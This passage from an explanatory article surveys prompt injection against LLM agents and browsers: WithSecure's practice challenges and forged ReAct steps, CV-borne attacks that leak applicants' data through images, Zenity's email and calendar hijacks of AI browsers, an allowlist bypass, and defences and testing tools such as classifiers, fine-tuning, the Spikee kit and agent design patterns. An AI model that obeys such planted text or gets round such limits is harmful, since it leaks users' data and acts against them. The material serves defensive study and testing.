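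People can also practise on purpose-built applications. WithSecure Labs' *Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent* (2023) adapts a challenge from the BSides London security conference. Players try to make a chatbot reveal another customer's transactions and then a user's password. The instructions include two ways to get the transactions: an ordinary attempt to override the developer's rules, and a forged sequence of ReAct steps, which they describe as reliable. The chatbot needed GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo because GPT-3.5 Turbo could not use tools reliably enough for the exercise. The consultants also have two public challenges, which WithSecure describes as practice against ReAct agents (MyLLMBank) and a more advanced exercise in attacking several model calls in sequence (MyLLMDoc).

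In Capitella's experience of penetration tests, prompt injection and jailbreaks are a fairly low security risk if a chatbot has no confidential data and cannot take actions, because only the attacker sees the bad output. The company might still be embarrassed by a screenshot, face legal trouble over advice on something illegal, or pay for very long answers. He told Practical AI that asking whether a model is secure is "pretty meaningless" by itself. He would ask what data it has, what tools it can use, who the attacker is and who could be harmed.

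This seems right, but it is easy to misjudge which chatbots qualify. Workout Planner, a fitness app that writes exercise plans, had no tools that could send an email or move money. It still leaked personal data, because the developer had put the user's profile in the prompt to personalize the plans.

### Counting the attacks that fail

Later researchers have measured what the WithSecure demonstrations left out. In 2026, Rashidi ran 460 trials with 20 office tasks, such as finding and summarising a financial report. Each task called for three tools in a planned order, and Rashidi put hostile text in the result of one tool at a time. An attack counted as successful only if the agent used the attacker's target, such as an email address, in a real tool call.

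With GPT-4o-mini, the position of the text made a large difference:

| Tool result containing the text | Agent followed it | Agent got that far but did not follow it | Agent finished before reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Second | 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Third | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Fourth | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Fifth | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

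The fall from 60% to zero is mostly due to how soon the agent finished. If the first tool gave it the answer, it stopped and never saw the hostile text. Rashidi also suggests that an agent in the middle of a task is harder to divert, but only seven trials reached the text at the second position and seven at the third, too few to tell. The zeros for the fourth and fifth positions are little evidence about agents that make dozens of tool calls, because none of these tasks needed more than three.

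Wording also had an effect. GPT-4o-mini followed 5 of 20 attacks with the least effective wording and 15 of 20 with the most effective. Rashidi reports no significant differences, but compared each wording only with the original. The difference between the least and most effective wordings is too large to attribute to chance.

Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the attacks. When the attacker's text was in the first tool result, Haiku answered without using any tool in 9 of 20 trials, so it never saw the text. In the other 11 it used at least one tool and still did not follow the attack. Rashidi predicts that Haiku's rate would rise towards GPT-4o-mini's 60% if it had to use tools every time. Those 11 trials are evidence against this, although with so few, the true rate could still be as high as about a quarter.

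*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a much larger test, a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was hijacked at least sometimes, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates average over good and bad attacks, so they don't measure how often a skilled attacker with a method that already works would succeed. Some methods worked on several families of models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

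### Released browsers, two years after Taxy AI

Attackers have still got into finished products despite low average rates. In August 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger published a report a day on prompt injection flaws in AI tools. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot among the tools he had covered by the middle of the month.

A year later, the Israeli security company Zenity showed attacks on five AI browsers and browser assistants at the Black Hat conference, as CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reported. The targets were Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. The attack on Claude in Chrome began much like the Taxy AI mailbox demonstration, with one prepared email and a user who asked for a summary of the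 inbox, but its consequences went much further. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that the attack stole the victim's Gmail contents, shared their entire Google Drive with the attacker and took over their Slack, X and Claude accounts.

With only a calendar invitation, the attacker hijacked Comet and obtained the contents of the user's password manager. Zenity advertises the attacks as needing "zero human intervention", which is a slight exaggeration in this case because the user had to ask for a summary. But that was an ordinary request, and the user did not have to submit a code as in the 2024 Gemini test.

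The Claude attack also worked in the mode where the assistant asks before acting, so having a user watch the screen is less reassuring than WithSecure Labs suggested. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows these attacks, doubts that frequent approval requests keep people safe, because people get tired of clicking OK.

Zenity told all five companies before the talk. Some released patches, while others said the behaviour was intended. Perplexity blocked Comet's access to files on the user's computer, but Zenity got around the block twice.

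## From 2024: defences and a tool for testing them

WithSecure's consultants compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases, to explain why they could not offer developers a complete fix. Programs send commands to databases in SQL. If a website pastes a visitor's search term straight into a command, the visitor can type SQL instead, and the database will run it. Developers can prevent this by sending the command with a blank in it and sending the visitor's text separately. The database parses the command before filling in the blank, so it treats the text only as a value to look up.

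LLMs do not parse their input or clearly separate data from instructions, according to Capitella's November 2024 slides. Hull and Capitella add in *Domain-specific prompt injection detection* that training cannot cover every possible prompt. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and parts of words) and room for 4,096 of them could receive 50,000 to the power of 4,096 different full-length prompts. Nearly all of those would be gibberish, so the figure is a poor guide to how many attacks exist. But developers train mainly on the requests they expect, and attackers can try other kinds.

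The consultants therefore recommended using several imperfect defences together. By November 2024 they had published two experiments and a one-page checklist.

### A classifier for job applications

Hull and Capitella built a sample recruitment application in which GPT-4 Turbo picks the best of several applicants. In their attack, one CV contains instructions that make the model leak the other applicants' names, email addresses and phone numbers through an image, as in Workout Planner.

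To catch such CVs before they reached GPT-4 Turbo, Hull and Capitella made a classifier, a model that only sorts texts into categories. They fine-tuned (further trained) DistilBERT, a small language model, on ordinary CVs, prompt injections from a public collection, and CVs containing injections.

After ten rounds of training, the classifier sorted 82.5% of the test texts correctly. It caught 77.5% of the attacks, and 86% of the texts it flagged were attacks. These percentages fit a test set of 80 texts, half of them attacks, in which the classifier caught 31 attacks, missed nine and raised five false alarms. The same arithmetic gives 32 attacks caught and one false alarm after the first round. The extra training seems to have made the classifier slightly worse, although with so few texts the difference could be chance.

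Hull and Capitella contradict themselves on false alarms, calling them a problem in one sentence and rare in the next. The classifier wrongly flagged five of 40 harmless texts, which is a lot for a recruiter with hundreds of applications to read. In the sample application, they flagged a CV only if the classifier put the probability of an attack at 95% or more. That should reduce false alarms but miss more attacks, though they gave no figures for this threshold. When they tried the classifier by hand, it recognised attacks in several languages, including French and Japanese, and accepted ordinary CVs, but it also flagged the sentence "This is a test".

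### Training a model to ignore marked text

A developer can also train the model that performs the task to ignore planted instructions. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Resist Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Bradshaw and Capitella used Llama3-8B, a small downloadable model from Meta, to answer questions about emails and articles. They put markers around the outside text and instructed the model to treat everything between the markers as data. Each of their 10,000 training examples had a text, a question about it and an ideal answer that ignored any planted instructions. The training took about half an hour.

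Bradshaw and Capitella tested both models with attacks that tried to make them include a particular word in their answers. The original model resisted 64% of the attacks and the fine-tuned model resisted all of them. The researchers expected the fine-tuned model to remain vulnerable to kinds of attack that were missing from its training data. They did not have time to check whether it had become worse at other tasks, and the attack test could not show this, because a useless answer without the word would also have passed. The defence depends on the markers being genuine, so the application also has to remove any copies of them from incoming text.

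### The canvas, and people who click "approve"

The checklist, WithSecure's *LLM Applications Security Canvas*, is based on the consultants' work for clients. It has four rules: treat the LLM as untrusted, validate its outputs, validate its inputs, and suspend users who keep attacking it. Capitella's November 2024 slides show an earlier version without the suspension rule.

Validating outputs would have stopped the recruitment attack even if GPT-4 Turbo had followed every instruction in the hostile CV. The canvas has developers block links and images unless they come from an approved list, and a program can check an image's address without recognising an attack. It also has them limit the model's tools and permissions, so that a hijacked model can do less.

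Suspending offenders makes sense when the attacker has an account to suspend, such as when a customer tries forty false stories on a shop's refund chatbot. It makes less sense when a stranger emails instructions to someone else's assistant, because the stranger has no such account and suspending the mailbox's owner would punish the victim.

The canvas calls for human approval of every sensitive action. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that this slows down the automation people wanted from the agent. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has since published a test of how well 1,053 paid developers reviewed such requests. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission request. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, according to Willison in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*.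 Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic alternative to these requests, would have blocked 89% of the commands.

Anthropic had a stake in the comparison, because it was about to make auto mode the default for most users of its coding agent. The developers may also have been less careful in a paid study than they would be with their own files. Still, 13.6% is so low that human approval looks like a poor main defence for an agent that asks every few minutes. Approval may work better for rare, important actions such as bank transfers, but the study did not test that.

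### Measuring attacks with Spikee

Developers also need to test whether their defences work. Capitella thought most existing tools were benchmarks for comparing models. They had huge sets of generic attacks and often needed another LLM to judge the results, which made them awkward for testing one client's application. The consultants made Spikee to build a small set of attacks for a particular application.

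Capitella, in *Spikee*, demonstrates it on an invented webmail application with a button that summarises the inbox:

1. **Choose a harm.** The inbox contains an email with a password reset code. The attacker wants the summary to leak the code through an image.
2. **Build a dataset.** Spikee combines an ordinary email about a colleague's holiday with the attacker's request, in 60 versions that differ in wording and layout.
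3. **Run it.** Spikee submits each version to the application together with two genuine emails, one of which contains the code.
4. **Judge the outputs.** Spikee searches each summary for a string that should appear only if the attack worked.
5. **Compute the attack success rate.** The attack worked 19 times out of 60, or about 32%.

Seven of the 15 kinds of wording never worked, but Spikee had tried each of those only two to six times. The overall success rate depends on the mix of attacks. Adding another hundred weak attacks would make the rate much lower for the same application, but a real attacker would still need only one of the 19 that worked.

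Tests of a guardrail also need to measure how often it blocks harmless messages. In an invented example, 50 of 200 hostile emails succeed without a guardrail, a rate of 25%. The guardrail blocks 180 of the 200, and five of the remaining 20 succeed, so the rate falls to 5/200, or 2.5%. The tester then sends 1,000 harmless emails and the guardrail blocks 20, a false alarm rate of 2%.

Those rates are less useful in a real inbox, where few emails are hostile. If the company receives 10,000 emails a day and ten are hostile, a guardrail with the same rates blocks nine hostile emails and about 200 harmless ones. Only about 4% of the blocked emails are attacks, and someone has to find the harmless ones or do without them.

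Reversec's *Spikee* (2025) reports an early test of real guardrails on 238 attacks and 30 harmless documents. Meta's PromptGuard has two rows because it gives separate scores for injections and jailbreaks.

| Guardrail | Attacks caught | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| InjecGuard | 100% | 1 of 30 |
| Azure Prompt Shields | 91% | 4 of 30 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 88% | 1 of 30 |
| Meta PromptGuard, injection score | 76% | 10 of 30 |
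| Meta PromptGuard, jailbreak score | 44% | 3 of 30 |

Thirty harmless documents are too few to measure false alarms well, since one false alarm in 30 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%. Reversec also gives the share of flagged texts that were attacks. It was 98% for Azure Prompt Shields, but only because the test had eight times as many attacks as harmless documents. The share would be lower in an ordinary inbox, where harmless messages far outnumber attacks.

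The same early tests covered models without guardrails, and they suggest that markers around outside text, used alone, can make attacks more likely to succeed. GPT-4o followed 57% of the attacks with a bare prompt, 69% with markers, and 29% with both markers and a system message, which carries the developer's standing instructions.

Capitella warns that a low attack success rate does not mean an application is secure. Spikee tried a fixed list of known attacks, while a determined attacker can study each failure and adjust. Researchers using adaptive attacks have broken leading models nearly 100% of the time under some conditions. The rate also measures only the harm the tester chose, so an application that never leaks a reset code might still write a false security warning.

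### Reversec's agents with less freedom

The consultants took Spikee with them when they became Reversec. Reversec's *Simple Prompt Injection Kit for Evaluation and Exploitation* describes version 0.9.4, which the tool had reached by late 2026. Spikee can now carry an attack through several turns of conversation and adapt it to the target's answers. It can also use an LLM as a judge, a feature Capitella had originally left out on purpose. Searching for a fixed string is enough to detect a leaked code, but not to determine whether a paragraph of advice is harmful.

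Reversec has also released sample programs for six agent designs. *Secure LLM Agent Design Patterns* describes them as teaching material that should not be used in live products. The designs come from the paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current language models. They propose restricting the agent so that, once it has read untrusted text, the text cannot trigger a harmful action.

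In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to a manager, it plans to read today's calendar and then email the manager. A hostile calendar entry can't add another action or change the recipient, although it can still change what the email says. The agent also can't change its plan in response to legitimate information. If the user asks only for a summary of the inbox and an email from the landlord moves an inspection, the agent can report the new date but can't correct the calendar, because the plan didn't include that.

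The dual LLM pattern, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues credit to Willison, divides the work between two models. A privileged model has the tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model processes that text and has no tools. If the user wants to write to an address that appears in an email, the quarantined model finds the address, and ordinary software stores it under a label. The privileged model then asks for a message to that label, and the software fills in the address. The email can't hijack the privileged model, which never sees it, but that model also can't notice that the address looks wrong or choose its next step based on what the email says.

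Neither design alone would have prevented Capitella's Gemini attack, in which the damage came from a false message in a summary. An agent that shows its user free text from an untrusted email can still pass on false information.

Limits outside the model can have gaps too. Anthropic allowed Claude's web tool to open only certain addresses, so that an attacker could not make it put private data into a new address. Willison describes how Ayush Paul got around this limit in 2026 by using the tool's ability to follow links on pages it had already opened, and extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed that ability, a much simpler fix than retraining a model.

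### How well models resist in 2026

In a 2024 interview with the security conference DeepSec, Capitella said that aligning current LLMs was harder than it looked and "possibly intractable". He thought getting rid of jailbreaks and prompt injection would probably take some other advance in AI. Models have become much more resistant since then, but results vary between tests, and the companies that sell the models ran or paid for many of those tests.

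Gray Swan, which sells AI security testing, ran the public competition in which attackers hijacked all 13 models at least sometimes. It designed the contest with British and American government institutes and with AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that successful attacks continued at a roughly constant rate until the end, so a longer contest would probably have produced more. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on each of the others 44% to 81% of the time.

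Anthropic later published results for its newer Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes an attack success rate of 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had rates of 3.1% and 20.0%. Even 0.2% could be enough for an attacker who doesn't care who the victims are. An attack with that success rate would hijack about 20 assistants if it reached those of 10,000 people.

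OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 ranked Luna, another version of the model, as slightly safer than Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% of the time against Luna. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Luna did far worse than Sol, with attacks succeeding 43.9% of the time within 15 attempts.

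Tests that rely on human attackers may also be too easy to pass. OpenAI tried its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against the older GPT-5.1 in scenarios from Gray Swan's contest. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

The success of attacks also depends heavily on the agent's environment. In Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and still 57.1% with them. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Zenity presented its attack on Claude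 in Chrome only weeks later, though Zenity may have used an earlier model.

Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test coding agents on 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could catch a malicious software package whose setup instructions look normal.

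Capitella was talking about eliminating the problem, so these results don't refute him. Schneier still thinks prompt injection can't be prevented in general, but agrees that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. For someone deciding what to let an agent do, the possible damage matters as much as how often attacks succeed. After 6,000 attempts to break one assistant had failed, Willison (2026) still advised against using such a system where a successful attack could do irreversible harm.
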